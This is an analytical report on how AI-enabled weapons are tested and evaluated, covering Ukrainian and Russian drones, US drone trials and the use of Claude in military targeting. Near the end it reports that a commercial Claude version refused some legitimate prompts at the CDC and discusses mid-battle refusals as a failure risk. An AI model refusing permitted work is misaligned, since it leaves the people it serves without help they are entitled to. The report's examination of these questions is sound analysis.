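Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. A strike pilot usually needs a radio link to fly the drone into the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out the link within about 200 to 300 metres, just as the pilot has to aim. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even when the link works, it can lag by two or three seconds, and in that time a truck moving at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres.

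Ukrainian companies sell modules that take over for this last stretch. CSIS watched a demonstration of one, made by The Fourth Law, that costs about $50 to $100. The pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps flying toward the truck.

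A drone used this way is semi-autonomous under US policy because a person chooses the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on who selects the target, whatever else the software does. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* treats target locking and terminal guidance as specific, predictable tasks that need little computing power.

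Such a narrow purpose is easier to test than Project Maven's. The software only has to follow what the pilot marked, so it doesn't need to distinguish a tank from a tractor, and the rarity of tanks matters much less. It can still fail by switching to a similar vehicle nearby. Testers should count these switches separately from ordinary misses, because the drone then hits something nobody chose.

Experts told the BBC that Ukraine's Hornet, one of the newer drones, finds and tracks targets itself after launch towards a designated area, as reported in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). If so, a good record at following marked targets is little evidence that a Hornet will choose the right ones.

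### The claimed rise in hit rates

In March 2025 CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It based these figures on interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on them. It cited no trial or count of launches. Agreement among people who use the drones is some evidence, but some of the interviewees sell the navigation modules, and the interviewees may have heard the figures from one another.

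The upper figure had already appeared as a forecast in July 2024, when a Ukrainian official told Reuters that AI-operated drones could reach hit rates of around 80%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The official said most units then had hit rates of 30–50%, and new pilots had rates as low as 10%. Operators gave CSIS similar numbers, with 10–15% for most missions using cheap FPV drones and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. A 75% hit rate would therefore be at least five times that of most cheap FPV missions, but 1.5 to 2.5 times that of highly skilled pilots.

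The definition of a hit is loose. Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the damage would destroy it. Even with a 75% hit rate, the rate of destroyed tanks could be much lower.

It is also unclear whether the percentages count every launch or only the drones that reached the target area. Suppose pilots launch 100 ordinary drones, of which 50 reach the target area and 15 hit. They then launch 100 guided drones, of which 50 reach the target area and 38 hit. Hits have risen from 15% to 38% of launches, or from 30% to 76% of arrivals. Comparing the ordinary drones' hits per launch with the guided drones' hits per arrival would wrongly show a rise from 15% to 76%.

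CSIS adds that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Unless somebody counted the drones, this is the hit-rate claim in another form, because the average number of launches per hit is one divided by the hit rate. That gives 8.3 drones at a 12% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%.

AI guidance very probably helps drones hit their targets. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* relays the account of a pilot who hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away and was certain he would have failed without the guidance. How much it helps is less clear, especially against moving targets. The maker of one module, ZIR, claims it can hit vehicles travelling at 64 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

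Few units could have had much experience with guided drones when CSIS did its interviews. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of the drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, so a lot of money depended on whether the figures were right.

A controlled trial can measure how often AI-guided drones hit their targets, because testers know how many took off and where each one ended up. In 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, ran large trials away from the front. According to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. Fifty launches would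 be enough to measure a hit rate of 75% to within about 12 percentage points. The ministry announced at the same time that AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold, but that figure measures use and would be the same whether the drones hit 40% or 80% of their targets.

### From battlefield video to a new version

Ukraine's developers have a huge supply of recent video of the enemy. A defence ministry team called Avengers labels drone footage to written standards, which cover details such as resolution and season. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera and flying height, then train its model inside the ministry's protected system.

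The team keeps a separate collection to measure how well the models perform. For a given tank, it includes pictures of the tank in other colours, in bushes and under an anti-drone net. The team calls this a validation dataset, but it serves much the same purpose as the independent test set that the US manual on operational testing requires. Its main limit is that it can include only video that reached the ministry.

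Developers learn about faults more informally. ZIR's maker asks new pilots what went wrong and changes the product. Some developers go to the front. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes a brigade and a manufacturer, TENCORE, trying out AI navigation for a ground robot during a combat mission, which served as both developmental and operational testing.

Developers can release new versions quickly. Zvook is a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by their sound. Its engineers need about a week to record a new type of drone and retrain the model, and they then update every station remotely.

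The ministry formally approves each module as a product. It codifies the module, registering it as a standard item in line with NATO rules, and accepts it into service so that the forces can buy it in quantity. Ukraine approved 140 drone systems and 33 ground robots in the first nine months of 2024, about two every three days. CSIS does not describe a separate approval for later software updates. If there is none, an update can make a module behave quite differently a month after its approval, and the approval has the same weakness as a technology readiness level.

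### American drones under Russian jamming

Several American drones that suited their makers' home market did badly in Ukraine. Skydio's X2 was easy to jam because it used fixed radio frequencies. The company had designed it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan faced enemies with little or no jamming equipment. Skydio told CSIS that it had warned of the weakness. Ukrainska Pravda's *US worried its drones failed to turn tide in Ukraine* (2024), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, quotes the company's chief executive calling the X2 "not a very successful platform on the front lines".

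Anduril, another American company, sent Ukraine about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones early in the war. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters, in a report carried by LexisNexis, that the company had misjudged how terrain and jammed satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril's spokesperson replied that everyone was having problems with jamming at the time. Ukraine's security service also stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after they lost contact and missed targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. The company maintains that the drones hit many Russian targets.

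These failures were mostly in radios and navigation, so they are weak evidence about learned software. But they show the danger of a statement of purpose that describes the wrong adversary. The X2 was built for a war without serious jamming, so no test against that requirement would have found the fault. Skydio's staff later visited Ukraine more than 30 times, and the company's next drone, the X10D, can change frequencies and navigate without GPS.

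Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in a different order in 2024. The aircraft first flew on a Ukrainian test range against seven powerful jammers operating at once. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found an air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. That mission helped win an order for more than 200 aircraft, but it is very weak statistical evidence, because by the success-testing formula one success in one attempt demonstrates a reliability of only 5%. Most of the measurable evidence of the V-BAT's resistance to jamming came from the range.

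### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a small, winged Russian attack drone that carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that the drone searches for and selects targets by itself (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). If it also attacks them without an operator's approval, it is an autonomous weapon system under the US definition. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) repeated the claims but cautioned "if these reports are true".

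The best evidence comes from wreckage. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that drones recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile-phone networks, while those from October and November had no modem or other external link. Nobody could have steered the later drones in flight. They also carried a small, powerful computer, which reportedly ran a common object-detection neural network. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

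A drone's components are better evidence of what it could do than of what it did. A V2U without a modem might search for its own targets, or it might fly to stored coordinates and use its neural network only to correct its final dive.

Reports of the V2U's behaviour are harder to check. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route when they detected vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Bondar infers from this that the group selected its own targets. But the attack happened months before the first V2U without a modem was found, and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a two-way mobile link, so an operator could have redirected them. The idea that the drones recognise each other by markings on their wings is also an inference, as Bondar acknowledges. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* attributes the estimate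 of 30 to 50 flights a day to one Ukrainian specialist's social media posts.

Even careful analysts give inconsistent descriptions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems and "learning from every engagement". The claim about learning is doubtful for this drone, because an attack drone that has no communications link and destroys itself cannot send back a record of what it hit. Its makers would need a second drone to watch it.

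Overall, the performance of Russia's recognition software seems mixed. In December 2026, UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* reported analyst Rob Lee's view that the software still makes a significant number of errors.

### War as a test

The case for testing in war is strongest where planners have trouble imagining the conditions. In war, the enemy has every reason to find the drone's weaknesses, and the bad weather and exhausted pilots are real. Makers also hear about faults within days and have a strong incentive to fix them. The Pentagon kept a requirement for years that left drones open to jamming, and the war exposed the problem almost at once.

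But a test range with a jammer would have exposed it too, so the X2 example shows only that easy tests are bad, not that combat is the best test.

Combat records are also incomplete. Guidance software matters most after jamming has cut the drone's link to its pilot, but losing the link also stops the pilot's video. Unless another drone is watching, nobody sees the part of the flight that the software controlled. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones and confirms 45 hits and 15 misses, while the other 40 disappear. Leaving out the missing drones gives a hit rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because units have more reason to film and share hits than misses.

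Even clear footage of a hit may not show whether AI or a human pilot guided the drone. ZALA Aero, the maker of Russia's Lancet attack drone, publicised a strike on a fast Ukrainian drone boat, and its descriptions of the Lancet suggest that AI guides the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar that the Lancet's movements looked more like those of a human pilot. The Lancet's log might have settled the question if it had survived.

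Harm to civilians is harder still to count. Testers on a range can inspect where each miss landed, but in the war many misses land behind enemy lines, where the side that launched the drone cannot investigate. The people who might report a wrong hit are often dead, displaced or under the other side's control. A drone can therefore have a good combat record that leaves out its worst errors.

Comparisons between guided and unguided drones are unreliable too. If commanders give guided drones to their best pilots, or save them for large and stationary targets, those drones will hit more often even if the guidance does nothing. An army could avoid this by using a lottery to distribute a limited supply of guidance modules among similar units, then counting every launch. The lottery would add little burden, since most units have to wait for the modules anyway.

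Finally, good results on one front may not hold on another. Ukrainian developers prefer to train small models on small, specialised datasets, because these models run on cheap chips and often do better at a single job. They could lose accuracy on a different front, as Maven's software did when it moved from deserts to the Philippines.

### When evidence expires

A drone's test results can become outdated even if the drone does not change. The ministry trial required the software to acquire its target from at least 500 metres. If Russian jammers reach 300 metres, that leaves a margin of about 200 metres. If Russia fields portable jammers that reach 800 metres, pilots will lose the link before they can mark a target from 500 metres, so a drone that still passes the trial will fail in combat.

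Changes in the fighting can also make a model less useful. Early in the invasion, the Avengers team trained models on video from fixed roadside cameras. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their vehicles stopped moving freely along those roads, and the models lost most of their value. Conventional weapons have the same problem. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Old results for Ukraine's jammers therefore no longer applied.

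Anduril's chief executive relays Ukrainian estimates that a drone typically has a life span of about four weeks (Michigan Public, 2024). If that means its useful life at the front, long tests are hardly worth running. The 299 passes over friendly vehicles in the earlier example took two weeks, so the result would be useful for only about two more.

Armies therefore have to choose which changes justify new tests. The number of lines of code that changed is a bad guide, because a learned model can behave very differently after a little retraining. It is better to ask which earlier result the change could have made false:

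| Change | Result now in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the tracking software | How well it stays on a target | Trials on old video, then flights |
| The maker fits a new camera or airframe | Tracking and steering | Flights against moving targets |
| The maker changes the radio, or the enemy's jammers reach further | Whether pilots can get close enough to mark a target | Flights against current jammers |
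| The enemy adds nets, smoke or decoys | Tracking, and whether pilots mark real targets | Trials with ordinary pilots and new video |
| The army lets the software choose targets | Nearly everything | A new test plan, with civilian and friendly vehicles present |

Running the software on old video is the easiest of these tests, since a computer can process thousands of clips overnight. It can reveal that a retrained model has lost an ability. But the clips show the enemy as it was when they were recorded, and they can't test steering.

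Units can also track hit rates in combat to see whether earlier test results still hold. With ten launches, a unit would usually detect a collapse in the hit rate but miss a modest decline. The same is roughly true of checking recognition software with ten labelled images. But the unit has to know the outcome of all ten launches, including those in which the drone disappears.

### Fixed and evolving requirements

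*Defining Autonomy* argues that the military should start with a simple problem statement and then let users drive development, whereas traditional programmes write the requirements first and test against them years later. Its main example is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, which began in 2016 as a digital map drawn up by volunteers. Delta grew one application at a time as soldiers asked for more, so nobody could have written its full requirements at the start.

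Russia's experience has been similar. Bondar contrasts the company Kronshtadt, which announced ambitious plans for drone swarms in 2021 but has no confirmed swarm in service, with the Molniya, a cheap attack drone that volunteers first built in small workshops. The state paid to mass-produce the Molniya only after it had worked in battle. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in a month.

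This comparison makes discovery through use look better than it is, because the Molniya is one of hundreds of workshop projects and most of the others did not get the same support. Soldiers tested many of the failures in combat. An army at war may accept such failures, since it is losing people anyway, but an army at peace has no combat trials to learn from.

Another risk is that a weapon's purpose changes without anyone noticing. The Fourth Law's five-step plan starts with guidance onto a target the pilot has marked, and later steps add automatic targeting and flights in complete radio silence. The module earned its good combat record with pilots choosing the targets, so that record isn't evidence that the software can choose them well, even though each step looks like an upgrade to the same module. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent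 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Use is a good way to discover which task is worth doing, and Ukrainian pilots learned that they needed help with the last few hundred metres long before anyone could have written a formal requirement for it. But a trial can show whether a version is good enough only if somebody has decided beforehand what counts as a hit and how many errors are tolerable. The ministry defined a hit for its trial in a few lines, which it can rewrite next month if the jammers improve. Limits on harm to civilians and friendly troops should be set before use, because discovering them through use means causing the harm.

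*Defining Autonomy* recommends setting measures of what "good" looks like before deployment and experimenting in US exercises instead of waiting for a war. If the opposing team has real jammers and is free to change its methods, the exercises could reproduce some of the surprises of combat and let testers record every miss, although that team would still have to guess what a real enemy will do next.

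## Drone boats and Army drones in American trials, 2025 and 2026

Testers at an exercise can count every launch and recover the wreckage, which is seldom possible in war. The US Navy and Army ran large trials of new drones in 2025 and 2026, and much of the equipment failed. No public evidence links these failures to a learned model. Most known causes were problems with ordinary software, batteries, cooling, radio links and training.

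### The Navy's drone boats

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 uncrewed boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Personnel worked overnight and towed boats to shore until 9 a.m. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces this account from a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely, but four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration.

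Reuters reported two other accidents that summer. In one, an uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but was rescued and declined medical attention. Then in July, off California, a boat stalled during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the first from the side and flew over its deck. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea the other.

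One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. If the source is right, testing each program separately could easily have missed the problem. For example, the autonomy software might have listed a boat as switched off while the boat's own controller was still accepting commands to accelerate.

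Idling after a rejected input is a sensible safety rule for one boat in empty water, and like the X-62A's backup turn, it is simple enough to check. Near other vessels, a stationary boat is an obstacle, and the boat that was hit in July had stopped. Testers therefore need to try the safety response with other vessels moving nearby.

A learned model may still have played a part. The public accounts don't explain why the second boat failed to avoid the first. Its software may not have recognised a stationary boat, or it may never have received a command to stop.

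### The Army's drones at Fort Irwin

In July 2026 the Army brought nearly 10,000 people to Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, for ten days of simulated combat called Project Convergence Capstone 6. The 4th Infantry Division fought the fort's resident opposing force, which could choose its own tactics. According to *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, participants tried more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. The main one was Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that combines a division's data and runs AI applications on it.

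The Wall Street Journal reported in October that servers overheated and batteries ran flat and would not charge in temperatures close to 43°C. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over failing antennas. These details come from a summary of the report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026). The temperature reached 50.5°C at one point, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, which cites The Telegraph.

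Sergeant Ramontez Bennett flew Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone that he used mostly for reconnaissance. He said in DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) that the drone was more likely to overheat the longer it flew. He told the Journal that a gust could blow it into a hillside and that it lost its signal behind ridges. The opposing force also used jammers, which had already caused problems for American drones in Ukraine. The jamming disturbed the video until pilots flew higher.

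Flights were short, partly because the drones shared the airspace with the rest of the division. Five small drones once had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior Army officials had entered the area. Soldiers also wanted to save batteries and avoid losing drones, so they flew for at most half the maximum endurance. The Journal reported that they flew the drones without full autonomy or any AI assistance. DefenseScoop found somewhat more automation, including target tracking on some drones and software that let one operator fly three at once, but soldiers still identified targets by watching the video. The exercise therefore provided very little evidence about whether target-recognition models work in the desert.

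Some of the equipment did well. A platoon leader with one armoured vehicle left used a drone to make a simulated attack on passing enemy vehicles without exposing his team. A larger, water-cooled drone worked day and night. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) that the shared map had "really worked", because it let his staff see their own soldiers and where they believed the enemy was.

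Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, who led a reconnaissance squadron, told the Journal that new data-sharing technology had cut by two-thirds the time he needed to plan missions and pass on orders. This is one commander's experience, and faster planning may not produce better plans. The Journal also reported that AI tools had greatly sped up intelligence analysis and target selection, but this described American forces in general, not a result from Fort Irwin. To judge those tools, testers would need to know how many of the selected targets were right.

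### Where the faults lay

In January 2025, during an Army exercise in Germany, one of Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drones spun out of control and crashed near soldiers, according to LexisNexis. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the problem. At Fort Irwin, a drone made by Theiss UAV Solutions took ten minutes to get airborne even after its operators had waited for the battery to charge, while Ukrainian soldiers can launch a drone of similar size in under a minute.

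| Failure | Most likely source | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Boats reject inputs and idle, May 2025 | Software configuration | Whether a learned component was involved |
| Towed boat accelerates, 2025 | Ordinary software and crew | Who or what gave the command |
| Boats collide, July 2025 | Ordinary software and crew | Why the second boat didn't stop |
| Ghost spins and crashes, January 2025 | Hardware | Whether anyone outside Anduril confirmed the cause |
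| Bolt-M overheats, July 2026 | Hardware | How much the way soldiers flew it contributed |
| Drones lose signal behind ridges, July 2026 | Communications | How often it happened |
| Theiss drone launches slowly, July 2026 | Hardware, communications or crew | Which of them caused the delay |

The cause of the Theiss delay is hard to determine. The company's founder said its drones normally take off within three minutes. He suggested that the soldiers might have lacked training or that another company's communications component might have failed. The drones were also more than three years old, so their batteries may have deteriorated.

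Corporal Emiliano Lopez, who flew Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 drone, told DefenseScoop that it took up to ten minutes to assemble and had a 30-second buffer. A Teledyne spokesperson called the delay "suspect" and said the company had very little time to train the operators.

The Army had kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without contractor support. This made the exercise more realistic, but also made it harder to tell a malfunction from an operator's mistake. An engineer needs to know which occurred to repair the drone, but an army deciding whether to buy it can still use the finding that soldiers with this much training took ten minutes. If the Army intends to train them for longer, it should repeat the trial after the extra training.

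### How a weapon can fail when its model works

A recognition model is useful only if the rest of the weapon gets it to a place where it can see the target. In a fictional example, a drone has an 80% chance of launching on time, an 85% chance of avoiding overheating and an 80% chance of keeping its link. Its model then recognises the target 95% of the time. If these failures are independent, the drone succeeds on 52% of its missions:

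0.80 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.52

A perfect model would raise this to only 54%, while cooling that stopped all overheating would raise it to 61%. A programme that measured only the model would see a score of 95% and might spend its money improving the model, even though that was the part that least needed improvement.

The failures in a real desert are unlikely to be independent, since one hot afternoon can affect the batteries, servers and antennas together. The drone might then succeed on nearly every mission at dawn and hardly any at two in the afternoon, and an average success rate of 52% would not show the difference.

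Weight can make a drone unfit too. On their first day in the training area, scouts tried to carry a Neros Archer drone, its case and 11 batteries to an observation post. "Everyone was drained," one of them told DefenseScoop, and the team settled on two batteries. A test based on 11 batteries would greatly overstate how long these scouts can keep watch.

The Army already had experience with desert heat. It chose a site in Arizona for the 2020 Project Convergence partly for its harsh conditions, and temperatures there reached 120°F (49°C), according to Defense News' *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020). Anduril's spokesperson said the Bolt-M had undergone earlier tests in hot and cold environments. That is compatible with what happened at Fort Irwin, because a drone can work in hot air in a test chamber and still overheat when it hovers in full sun after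 an hour on a hot rock. The test plan has to combine the temperature with the way soldiers will use the drone.

### Demonstration, experiment and operational test

A demonstration is meant to show that a system can work. The organisers usually choose conditions that suit it, so observers learn little about how often it would fail elsewhere. At Fort Irwin, soldiers flew an Archer for reporters for exactly two minutes. In April 2025, three months before the collision, the Navy's drone-boat office announced a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats. An Anduril press release in Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026) describes sensors detecting an underwater drone and passing its track to an operator, a sequence that "played out repeatedly". To judge reliability, a tester would also need to know how many underwater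 drones got past.

The Army calls Project Convergence an experiment. A failure in an experiment can be as useful as a success, because the aim is to find out what happens. An Army spokesperson told the Journal that the exercise was meant to let particular units try drones in local fights and learn about the technology.

In an operational test, by contrast, the testers set the criteria beforehand, and independent evaluators report before officials decide whether to field the weapon. Fort Irwin had ordinary soldiers, difficult terrain and an enemy who could surprise them, which made it more realistic than many formal tests, but even a realistic trial needs a standard for passing. Officials have sometimes blurred the difference between experiments and operational tests. In 2020 the Army secretary, Ryan McCarthy, called Project Convergence "a much more effective means for operational tests".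 Officials have probably been more tempted to substitute experiments for operational tests since the Pentagon cut its independent testing staff in 2025.

The Journal headlined its report on the idled boats "We Do Fail … a Lot". The obvious defence of such a record is that controlled trials are meant to find failures. In line with this reasoning, Anduril acknowledged the Bolt-M's overheating and said that, after hearing from soldiers, it had made performance in extreme environments a priority. It told DefenseScoop that it was speeding up changes to operating procedures, software and cooling.

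This is a good defence when a trial has a stated question, records its results and can delay fielding. Without a stated question, even a large exercise may not test what people later say it tested. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said that Fort Irwin was also a chance to check manufacturers' claims. Anduril advertises a range of more than 12 miles for the Bolt-M, but Bennett had flown it less than half that far, so his flights could not test that claim.

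Army evaluators paired soldiers' complaints about NGC2 with digital logs to look for the cause of each fault. Observers also wrote down what soldiers learned about the drones, such as how many batteries to carry. But whether the Bolt-M was connected to NGC2 remained in dispute. Anduril said it was, but none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said their drones were on the network. A log of the connections should settle this.

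After the July collision in the Navy trials, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The unit is the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests.

It is harder to see what result at Fort Irwin could have delayed NGC2. A month before the exercise, Williams (2026) reported plans to expand NGC2's use in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*. On 29 July, as the exercise ended, the Army announced that it was ready to extend NGC2 across the force, according to DVIDS's *Army leaders*. Nearly two weeks later, the Army's evaluators were still working on the results and had nothing to share. Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that by 21 September the corps was receiving the system and giving up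 an older network.

The Army can answer that it had already done ten months of prototyping and smaller trials. Ellis called NGC2 "functional but not optimized", and Dan Driscoll, then the Army secretary, argued that moving too slowly was riskier than moving too fast. This argument is reasonable for software, provided that units can still fight when the software fails. As with the Air Force's uncrewed jets, it is weaker for hardware faults such as poor cooling. Before buying more Bolt-Ms for desert use, the Army could test how long the modified version can hover at Fort Irwin in July.

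## Language models in targeting: testing without a fixed purpose

The Bolt-M's overheating at Fort Irwin was clearly a fault, but it is much harder to agree on what counts as a fault in a language model. A language model is software that has learned from huge amounts of text to write a reply to whatever a user types. A headquarters can ask the same model to translate an intercepted message, summarise reports, write computer code or rank a list of targets, though its makers did not design it for any one of these jobs.

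### No situations to sample and no error to count

The army that wanted to find troop carriers wrote its purpose in five lines, from which the testers knew what to fly over, in what weather and how many mistakes to allow. If the same army had to state the purpose of a general-purpose model, it might write "help the staff". Testers can't draw a representative sample from that, because it doesn't specify the situations in which the staff will use the model, and the staff may later find new uses. The testers would therefore lack both the conditions and the weights they need to calculate weighted accuracy.

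Testers would also struggle to define an error. If an officer asks the model to copy a rocket launcher's coordinates from a report, the answer is right or wrong. If the officer asks for a summary of forty reports, leaving out a damaged bridge may or may not be an error, depending on whether anyone planned to cross it. If the officer asks the model to rank twenty targets, two experienced colleagues may put them in different orders, so testers have no single correct ranking to check against. They could measure how often the model agrees with a panel of officers, but the panel can be wrong.

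An overall score would hide these differences because, as with the troop-carrier software, it would depend on the mix of cases in the test. A model that copies coordinates well but ranks targets badly could score high or low.

Most of the difficulty goes away once somebody specifies a task. The task might be, "From the last day's reports, list every rocket launcher in this district, with its coordinates and the report they came from, for an intelligence officer who will check each entry against images. The list may miss 1 launcher in 10, and 1 entry in 50 may be something else." Testers can then collect old reports, have officers agree on the right lists, and count each kind of mistake. They may also find that part of the job doesn't need a language model. A few lines of ordinary code can check every coordinate on the list against the report, which is better than testing how often the model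 miscopies them.

### Claude in the campaign against Iran

In the 2026 American campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through the Maven Smart System. According to War on the Rocks, a defence commentary website, the command used it to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

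In its reported role, Claude provided decision support. It helped a headquarters draw up and rank a list of targets but did not aim or fire anything, so that role falls outside the US definition of an autonomous weapon system. Claude still needs testing, because a missile that meets all its own requirements can destroy the wrong building if the list is wrong.

The public does not know how often the list was wrong. The figure of a thousand targets in a day measures output, like the tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes that Ukraine's defence ministry announced, and would be the same whether 990 of the targets were right or 700. It is also unclear what "generate" means here. Claude might have found targets in raw intelligence that nobody had noticed, or it might have written up objects that analysts and Maven's image detectors had already marked. In the second case, a detector could mistake a lorry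 for a launcher, and Claude could then write it up as a launcher. Testing the language model alone would not reveal this error.

Prioritising targets is a separate task with its own mistakes. Even if every target on a list is real, the list may be poorly ordered, and aircraft may attack an empty depot before a loaded launcher.

The time available for checking is uncertain too. If one team reviewed the targets one after another, it had 86 seconds for each. If 20 officers shared the work around the clock, each target could have had about 29 minutes of one officer's time. Intelligence officials have publicly set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. At that rate, the same 20 officers would have 72 seconds for each decision. In 2003, Patriot crews with about that long to decide mostly accepted their computer's output.

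The Pentagon could still measure some of this. If investigators picked 299 of the 1,000 targets at random and found every one correct, they could claim with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 100 was wrong. Even that rate would allow up to ten wrong targets on the first day. Establishing what was at each place when the staff listed it would be hard, and may be impossible after a strike on enemy territory. It would have been easier to have the analysts who would use the model try it beforehand on old cases with known answers, and to compare their results with those of analysts working without it.

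### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The Pentagon at first accepted limits on Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

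Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was largely about reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and not from second-guessing the military's operational expertise. This is a claim about fitness for purpose, and a trial could test it for a particular weapon in a particular place. The court recorded it as the company's belief, based on training and testing, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. But whoever wants to field a weapon normally has to show that it works, so a lack of evidence counts against fielding it.

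Besides its argument about reliability, Anthropic said that giving up the limits would contradict its values. It also objected to mass surveillance partly because existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Both objections would remain even if the models scored better on tests.

The Pentagon's main reason was that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a broader reason in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which is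 what many defence contractors do. The restrictions he listed go well beyond the two that the court described as the remaining disagreement.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. This objection is serious because if a headquarters comes to depend on a model, a refusal in the middle of a battle is as much a failure as a wrong answer. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, where the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

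Testers could send the military version a few hundred lawful requests of the kind a military staff would make and count how many it refuses. This would address part of the Pentagon's worry about the model it already has, but it would not show how the next version will behave or whether the company will renew the contract.

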